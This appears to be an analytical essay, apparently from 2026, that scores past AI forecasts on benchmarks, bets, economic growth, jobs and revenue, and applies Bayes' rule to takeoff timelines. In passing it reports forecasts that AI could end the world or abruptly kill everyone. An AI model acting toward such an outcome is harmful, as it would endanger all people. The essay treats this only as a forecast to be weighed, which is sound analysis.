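He also predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But he describes these models as built on top of deep networks, so they look more like an advance within deep learning than something beyond it.

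In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (August 2026), Brooks declared seven more of his predictions correct before their deadlines, leaving 19 open. One of the seven was that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote helpers, which made the prediction more likely to fail. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in a year. But Waymo had already reached 14 cities by September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about 40, so Brooks will probably still be right, though by a much smaller margin than he expected.

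### Predictions of a stall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, argued in a March 2022 essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Minerva's large gain on the MATH benchmark came three months later, and GPT-4 followed within a year. A reader who took the essay as a forecast of what AI would soon be able to do would have been badly misled. Marcus's defenders can reply that he was writing more about reliability and understanding than test scores, and that language models still make things up.

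He did better when he was more specific. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at about the level of GPT-4, a price war, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no reliable fix for models inventing facts. Most of that was right. He also predicted no massive advance, which is more debatable because in December OpenAI announced o3, which made a twelvefold jump on FrontierMath.

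Marcus then made his clearest error, about mathematics. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress that followed in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after Schmidt spoke. Almost nobody else expected it either, but "pure fantasy" suggests a probability near zero, lower even than Todd's 7%.

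Brooks's and Marcus's predictions have been most accurate on products, robots and reliability, and least accurate on what AI can do with text, code and mathematics. Company leaders have made the opposite errors, the largest of them about cars. Each side can therefore list predictions that make it look far-sighted.

### Who picks the predictions

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026, and only one of the five had come true. Todd concluded that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The two assessments differ partly because the site scores whether an event happened by the predicted date, while Todd considers how late it was. Amodei's prediction about code, for example, counts as a miss on the site but fits Todd's conclusion.

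They also chose different predictions. By its own description, the site logs the "loudest" ones, and predictions usually get attention by being extreme. Todd looked at recent progress, mostly in areas where AI had done unusually well, and he had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Neither list is a random sample of what leaders said, and nobody has compiled one.

Even the one prediction the site lists as a success is doubtful. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he gave this a probability of "at least 16%", which is hardly a prediction that it would happen.

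The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids much of this problem. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades all of them without changing the wording, so the embarrassing ones can't be left out. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Most of the misses were on timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that took longer. It was right more often about companies' products and research than about investment and geopolitics. The authors grade themselves and give no probabilities, so their hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret.

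People who make public predictions can gain from striking claims. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and investors pay more for a company whose technology seems about to transform the world. In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by Tesla investors over Musk's statements about self-driving, accepting the company's argument that they were "corporate puffery". Sceptics also gain from attention, and Brooks runs a robotics company whose wheeled machines compete with the humanoid robots he criticises.

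Redwood Research recommends giving little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but believing specific figures in Anthropic's formal publications, where more people check them. That is a good reason to trust the 90% figure for September 2026 more than his claim of a year earlier. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the kind of document investors rely on when they buy shares, and a company can be taken to court for misstating facts in one.

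### Money bets

People who bet on a disagreement have to settle on exact terms, and the loser pays. In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought alarm about very short timelines was overdone, offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds. They would win if at most one event on a list had happened by the start of 2026. The list included an AI scoring above 90% on MATH, an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

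Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. Critics with nothing at stake rarely concede so quickly. The result is good evidence that Barnett and Besiroglu, who were both well informed, had underestimated progress on tests, but like AI Digest's survey, it is much weaker evidence for short timelines.

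By then Barnett had also bet on the other side. Bryan Caplan, an economist with a long record of winning public bets, had given ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics and graded its answers a D. In January 2023 he bet Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades, but that GPT-4 was a real advance.

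At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. On money alone, Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks he has more than about a 91% chance of winning (20 ÷ 22). He may have been less confident than that and accepted anyway, because the money goes to charity and the bet draws attention to the question.

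Bets work much less well on the outcomes that matter most. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect afterwards if he was right. That turns the bet into a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could earn that much elsewhere would break even on Yudkowsky's side without believing in any danger, so we can infer very little from the terms about how likely he thought it was. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich within a few years has a similar reason to ignore a small payout in 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu avoided these problems by betting on tests with a near deadline, but such a bet can't show what happens in a takeoff.

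## Forecasts of economic growth, jobs and revenue

Economic forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about intelligence because governments publish figures for output and employment. By late 2026, AI companies were earning far more than forecasters had expected, but AI had no clear effect on total growth or employment. These results are consistent with very different forecasts of what comes next.

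### Growth forecasts from 0.1% to 30% a year

In a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computing was about to cause an "economic singularity", in which growth keeps getting faster. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* summarises his model, which assumes that the number of workers stays constant, that technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and that firms can fairly easily replace workers with computers. Under these assumptions, capital earns a growing share of income, and growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation never changes. Nordhaus worked out six signs that should appear as an economy approaches a singularity, and the data contradicted four of them. In the published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

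Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether AI could push growth above 30% a year, which would double world output in less than three years. He argued that until about 1880, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, including research, extra output could pay for more AI and the loop would start again. He judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

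One of his reasons for doubt was a survey of experts on long-run growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, through 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 7%, or about $7 trillion, to global GDP over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*. The ten years start only once adoption is widespread. Goldman's economists assumed that AI could take over about a quarter of all work and that most displaced workers would find other productive work. The gain averages 0.68% a year over the decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

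Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, got a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. By his estimates, AI could affect about 20% of tasks, firms would find it worthwhile to use it on 23% of those within ten years, and their costs on those tasks would fall by 14.4%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

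That is a rise of 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that he estimates a larger rise in GDP, 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

Acemoglu's numbers imply that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years (20% × 23%), while Goldman's economists assumed about 25%. Goldman's share is a little over five times Acemoglu's, and its GDP forecast is higher by about the same factor. The methods differ in other ways, but most of the disagreement seems to be about how much work AI will do.

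| Forecast | Predicted effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | World growth above 30% a year is "plausible" | By 2100 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Global GDP 7% higher | Ten years from widespread adoption |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US GDP 1.1% to 1.6% higher | To about 2034 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Growth of 30% a year or more is possible | By about 2030 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US output 1.5% higher | To 2035 |
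| Congressional Budget Office | US output 1% higher | To 2036 |

Fortune (2026) reported the last two forecasts in the table. All the forecasts in the table are still unresolved. The only growth forecast that has resolved was modest. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The average since 1947 is 3.1%. AI investment was one of the causes. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, cited the government's first estimate that spending on computers and related equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4%, and spending on software at 9.6%.

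This is weaker evidence of AI's effects than it looks. Companies imported much of the equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production, so Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the net contribution as more modest. More importantly, building data centres is a cost of AI, whereas Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu were forecasting what AI would let everyone else produce.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of that. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That figure was published before the government revised GDP upwards. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The long-run average is about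 2%.

These figures can't yet show whether Goldman Sachs or Acemoglu was closer, because their forecasts differ by only about half a percentage point of growth a year. A single revision in November raised the third quarter's annual growth rate by 0.9 points, and growth had been only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Telling the two forecasts apart will take years of data and an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown without AI, whereas growth of 30% a year would be obvious.

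There is weak evidence that Acemoglu's forecast is too low. Generative AI assisted with about 5.7% of American working hours in 2025, already more than the 4.6% of tasks he expected it to affect within ten years. If his cost saving applied to all those hours, the gain would be 0.8%, above his ten-year forecast. But people may use AI during an hour without saving much time, and they may not use the time they do save to get more work done.

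Economists also disagree about whether recent productivity figures reflect the effects of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, saw a productivity revival that showed AI's power, and that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed to information and communication companies, which were producing more with fewer staff. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is sceptical. In its view, recent growth looks less like the boom of the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5% a year, than like the period after the financial crisis of 2009, when productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output grew.

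Revisions to the data support CSIS's reading. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. It found no extra output. The 4.3% growth in the third quarter of 2026 looks more like the 1990s, but one quarter is too short a period to establish a boom.

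In July 2026, researchers at Brynjolfsson's laboratory, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Their *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's six tests, using five measures, and adds seven measures of other kinds. For each of the twelve, the researchers simulate the range of values they would expect if the measure had stayed near its 2010 level. A result in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence.

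| Evidence of transformation | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research assets |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how far capital has replaced labour along supply chains |

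Both strong results come from trends that began well before ChatGPT. The researchers counted a continuing trend as evidence, which is reasonable because Nordhaus's model predicts a slow build-up. But a continuing trend doesn't show that anything changed when AI improved. The direct measures of growth and productivity were all neutral.

### Nearly half of American jobs

The best-known forecast about jobs, and probably the most misquoted, is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne asked machine learning researchers whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from the skills an occupation needs, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant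 that the model gave the occupation more than a 70% chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two.

That is a claim about what machines could do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs companies would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Many people nonetheless took 47% as the share of jobs that would disappear. That prediction has failed badly so far, because American employers have added roughly 20 million jobs since 2013. The two decades in Frey and Osborne's literal claim run until 2033.

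Their ranking of occupations has held up worse than the headline number. The model gave heavy truck drivers a 79% chance of being automatable and application software developers a 4% chance. AI now writes most of the code at some companies, while driverless vehicles are still limited to certain areas. The researchers surveyed in 2016 made the same kind of mistake.

Later studies estimated that a smaller share of jobs was at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, pointed out that people with the same job title do different things, and that many have some tasks that are hard to automate. They analysed individual workers' tasks and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, estimated 14% across 32 countries.

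Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, studied employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6% in the occupations most at risk and by 18% in those least at risk. The risk estimates therefore gave some indication of which jobs would grow more slowly, but not of how many would disappear.

### Entry-level office work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast is still open. Nobody will be able to score it properly, because he said "could" and gave no probability.

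The forecast is a long way from coming true. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, reaching 10% would take about 10 million more unemployed people. But the overall rate is a poor measure of how recent graduates are doing, because they are a small part of the workforce, and those who stay in education or take a café job don't count as unemployed.

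Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so this is roughly 0.3% of the total. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its past trend would predict, though few of them are likely to be people who lost their jobs to AI.

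The count depends on what companies choose to say. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may attribute its job cuts to AI because that sounds better to investors. Another may avoid mentioning AI because customers or staff would object. A company that stops hiring junior staff doesn't appear in the count.

A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired, and names AI as a possible cause.

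This fits Amodei's warning better than the layoff count does, but the timing makes the cause hard to identify. The decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, before most companies had done much with it. Interest rates had also just risen steeply, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. The gap is also measured from a trend, so if white-collar employment was growing unsustainably fast before 2020, some of the missing jobs would not have existed even without AI.

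Comparing workers in the same company is a better way to isolate AI's effect, because high interest rates and past overhiring should affect the whole company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with payroll records. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. This is the best evidence so far that AI is reducing entry-level hiring, but the decline is far short of half, and it also began in late 2022, which is suspiciously early for an effect of AI.

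### Revenue

Forecasters greatly underestimated revenue. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

Part of that miss came from old data. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

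| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

The AI 2027 figure is the most surprising, because the scenario was meant to describe unusually fast progress. Lifland and colleagues judged in August that events overall were behind the scenario, but the top company's revenue was 1.7 times the scenario's figure. Todd, the source of these 2026 figures, may have overcorrected in his own forecast. His median for the revenue of all the leading AI companies at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

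Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because customers are paying for something. But it can rise because a company charges more or because customers switch from other software, and businesses sometimes pay for tools long before they know whether the tools help. Revenue is good evidence that demand for AI has exceeded expectations, though weaker evidence of how much more those customers now produce.

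### Why total output has barely moved

These three companies' revenue started from almost nothing. Their annualised revenue rose from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, an increase equal to less than 0.1% of the roughly $32 trillion the American economy produces each year. Not all of that increase added to American output, because some customers are abroad and many are businesses that use AI to make something else.

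Most people also use AI lightly. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that usage rose from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, but only about 13% of working-age adults use it every day. The share of working hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in 2025. People mostly use it for separate tasks, such as drafting an email, without changing how they do the rest of their job.

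The tasks AI can't do then hold up the ones it can. If AI makes a share *s* of a job's tasks *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the worker's output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

| Share of tasks that AI makes ten times as fast | Output per worker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

A programmer who spent half her time coding gets less than twice as much done, even if AI codes ten times as fast. The same applies to whole industries. A drug company that finds promising molecules in days still has to wait years for clinical trials. Davidson took this seriously as an objection to explosive growth, because a few tasks that only people can do might limit everything else.

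The table also shows how a bottleneck can delay the gains from AI. Going from 10% of tasks to 50% adds 0.7 to the multiple, while going from 90% to 100% adds 4.7. An economy in which AI does a growing share of each job could therefore grow at an ordinary pace for years and speed up only when AI does nearly all of the tasks.

Economic statistics also lag. A company that reorganises around AI has to retrain people, clean up its data and redesign its procedures. National accounts treat most of that spending as an ordinary cost, so productivity looks worse than it is during the reorganisation and better than it is once the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson calls this the productivity J-curve. GDP also leaves out much of the benefit of free or very cheap products, and statisticians revise their figures for years.

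### Steady adoption or a late surge

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which are a large part of most jobs. The usual precedent for effects that wait on organisational change is the slow electrification of factories.

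Others think the effects will arrive late and suddenly. Brynjolfsson's J-curve is a mild version, in which investments made now produce returns within years. Davidson's loop is a stronger one, in which growth takes off once AI can replace people in most work. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds the most extreme version, expecting growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

All of them predict that AI will have little effect on total output at first, so ordinary growth in 2026 isn't strong evidence for or against any of them. Revenue slightly supports the late surge. If it tripled every year from $100 billion in July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, about 8% of today's American GDP. Growth that fast usually slows long before then, and Kapoor and his colleagues could fairly reply that much of the growth so far has come from coding, where answers are easy to check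 and customers are unusually keen on new tools.

The share of working hours in which people use AI would be more informative, especially outside software. If organisations set the pace of adoption, that share should rise by a few percentage points a year, however much the models improve. If AI's abilities have been the limit, a model that can handle whole jobs should spread much faster than earlier ones did, because firms could give it work as they would a new employee, with little reorganisation. The lag between a model's release and its routine use in hospitals, banks and government offices should then shrink with each generation.

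New companies offer another test of whether slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, because they have no old procedures to change. If it is, firms built around AI should be far more productive than established rivals and take their customers. If these firms need nearly as many staff for the same output, AI itself is still the bottleneck.

A surge as large as Davidson's would probably show up first in the industries that make computers and robots, since the loop can't run until machines can produce more machines with little human help. The Stanford laboratory tracks this by measuring the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital rather than labour, across the whole supply chain. That share would approach 100% in a self-sustaining loop, but as of July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

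## How far the record should move confidence

Economic data can't yet distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one, so anyone who wants to learn from past forecasts has to rely mainly on test scores, milestones and measurements of AI research. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such evidence should change a belief. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

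Odds of 3 to 1 mean that one hypothesis is three times as probable as its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose you trust two weather forecasters equally, one gives an 80% chance of rain, the other gives 20%, and it rains. The likelihood ratio is 4, and multiplying your even odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of your trust in the forecaster who expected rain.

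### Four surprises or one

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for four AI results that have since occurred. For each result, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the experts understood AI progress better.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
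| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios is right only if the results were independent. The product is about 65, which would lead someone who had trusted both groups equally to put more than 98% of their trust in the experts. If the results all amount to one observation, a fair summary is the geometric mean of the ratios (the fourth root of 65), which is about 2.8 and would put 74% of that person's trust in the experts.

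The results were not independent, because language models improved faster than either group expected and this raised all the scores. A superforecaster who had seen the MATH result first would have raised her MMLU forecast, so the MMLU result would have surprised her less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that scores on a later set of five benchmarks were also correlated across models, perhaps because the benchmarks all measure one underlying ability.

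A toy model shows how quickly extra results stop mattering. In it, language models either surge, which gives AI a 90% chance of reaching each result, or don't, which gives it a 5% chance. The experts' average forecast of 24.6% then implies that they gave a surge a chance of about 23%, and the superforecasters' 9.7% implies about 5.5%. One result gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the experts' favor, two give 4.0 and four give 4.2. A hundred more would still give 4.2, because the first few results make it clear that there was a surge, and the ratio then depends only on how likely each group had thought a surge was.

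The real ratio is probably somewhat higher than in this model, because the Olympiad medal came later than the test results and depended heavily on reasoning models, a partly separate advance. Treating the three tests as one observation and the medal as another gives a ratio of about 10.

Both ratios may also be too high, because the probabilities for the three tests are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, whereas Bayes' rule needs the chance of the actual score. If both groups' forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide, correcting for this would cut the product from 65 to about 21 and the geometric mean from 2.8 to about 2.1. A reasonable ratio seems to be between 2 and 10, well below 65.

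### The most that trust can do

Forecasting a takeoff is different from forecasting a test score. Suppose a fast school of forecasters gives a 30% chance of a takeoff by some set date, and a slow school gives 3%. If you start out trusting both schools equally, your overall probability is 16.5%. Both the forecasts and the equal trust are invented for illustration. Now suppose the fast school's forecasts of AI progress have done better, by one of the ratios above.

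| Likelihood ratio in favour of the fast school | Trust in the fast school | Chance of takeoff by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 50% | 16.5% |
| 2.8 | 74% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 28% |
| 65 | 98% | 30% |

The last column can never go above 30%, however many benchmarks the fast school gets right, because 30% is the school's own probability of a takeoff by that date. Even someone certain that the fast school is the better judge would therefore think that a takeoff by then will probably not happen. Unless the optimists who have been right about AI also said that a takeoff was likely, their record doesn't justify concluding that it is, as people sometimes do.

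The tournament's forecasts allow a similar calculation with real numbers. The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. Weighting the experts 2.8 times as heavily as the superforecasters gives 7%, and relying on the experts entirely gives only 9%.

Dependence between the results matters more if you start out sceptical. A sceptic who gives the fast school only 10% of her trust begins with a 5.7% chance of takeoff by the date. A ratio of 2.8 raises that to about 9%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to about 27%. Counting one surprise four times would therefore nearly triple her estimate, while it would add seven percentage points for someone who started out even-handed.

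To go above 30%, you need evidence about takeoff itself that would change the fast school's mind. The most obvious candidate is a measurement of AI speeding up AI research. Suppose a speed-up like the one METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 is four times as likely if a takeoff is coming by the date as it is otherwise. Someone at 23% would then move to 54%. If it were only twice as likely, they would move to 37%.

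So a single good measurement of acceleration could change people's confidence more than any number of test scores. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest reason they moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The right ratio is hard to judge, though, and it would be close to one if a new training method caused most of the speed-up, as nostalgebraist suggested.

### From test scores to takeoff dates

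The calculation above used the tournament's ratio, which assumes that people who expect an early takeoff forecast test scores as the experts did, and that people who expect a late one forecast them as the superforecasters did. There isn't much evidence for this. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people with short and long timelines scored about equally, which implies a ratio near one and leaves the 16.5% unchanged. Christiano and Yudkowsky do belong to different schools on takeoff, and their Olympiad forecasts imply a ratio of two, which would raise 16.5% to 21%.

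The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the tournament's early questions and views about the distant future, but this is weak evidence that no link exists. There were only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and the participants were so close in accuracy that their ranking must have been partly luck. The analysis could easily have missed a real link between skill and long-run views. Until a link is found, though, accuracy on these questions can't be used to decide whose long-run views to trust. The institute will check again after 2030, when the next questions resolve, whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long run.

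Test scores might also be weak evidence about timelines because the two schools, like Lifland and Erdil, may disagree less about the scores than about what follows from them. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models keep getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. On that account, both schools have been right, but about different things. Even RE-Bench, which was designed to measure the automation of AI research, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

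### Forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead

Research on long-range forecasting in other fields might show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, but there is very little of it. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes checks on long-term technology forecasts as almost non-existent. It cites one large review, by Fye and colleagues, in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those further ahead.

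That looks like a steep drop, but Muehlhauser found the study's comparison with random guessing unconvincing. He commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers on long-range forecasts alone, and found that hard to learn from too. Sometimes even a precise forecast was nearly impossible to check. For example, a 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers' two sources didn't give figures for that year. Many old forecasts seem to have been made with no plan to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser also looked into the popular claim that experts do no better than chance five years out, and found that accuracy declined with distance, but by less than he had assumed.

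The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and well-informed generalists for probabilities 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

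| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Growth in error per year of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

On proliferation, the specialists were clearly better than the generalists, and they also beat a rule that used the actual frequency of such changes, supplied in advance. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists, so their advantage didn't come only from predicting proliferation more often. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast over longer time horizons as it did on proliferation.

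This shows that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and only 34 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

Whether an AI takeoff is more like nuclear proliferation or more like border changes, for forecasting purposes, may depend on how regular its causes are. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock's team to commentators, endorses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that specialists have an advantage when causes are moderately regular, because anybody can forecast the effects of very regular causes and nobody can forecast those of very irregular ones. For example, a country needs reactors, enriched uranium and years of work to build a bomb, and a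 specialist can see those coming. Treisman also suggests that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over the long run than the short run.

Computing power and investment in AI have grown fairly steadily, but the date of a particular breakthrough can depend on when one company publishes, as the date of Minerva's score did. A forecaster might therefore predict the right decade but the wrong year. Steady growth in these inputs doesn't show whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does most of it. That depends on how fast good ideas run out, which nobody has a record of forecasting.

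Like nuclear war, a third subject in Tetlock's study, a takeoff has no precedent to count. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 18%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists' and generalists' forecasts were almost the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%). Knowing which group had been more accurate was no help with these longer forecasts, because the two groups barely disagreed.

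Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, reversing their ranking. Likewise, each year without takeoff improves the record of whoever gave it the lowest probability, until takeoff happens.

Tetlock's team concludes that debates like this one stall because neither side says beforehand what would change its mind, or by how much. They want rival schools to commit to likelihood ratios in advance. Christiano did so before the Olympiad result, but hardly anyone else in the AI debate has.

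### Forecasts that keep moving

The people best known for forecasting AI have changed their dates repeatedly. Critics take this as proof that they know very little, and defenders call it learning from evidence. Probability theory offers a test. A sound forecaster's next revision should not be predictable in direction, because if she can already tell which way the evidence will push her, she should move now. In symbols,

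probability today = average of the probabilities she expects to hold tomorrow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. If the model was better than they had expected, their reaction made sense. But someone who feels calm today and fully expects the next few models to frighten her should already be more worried.

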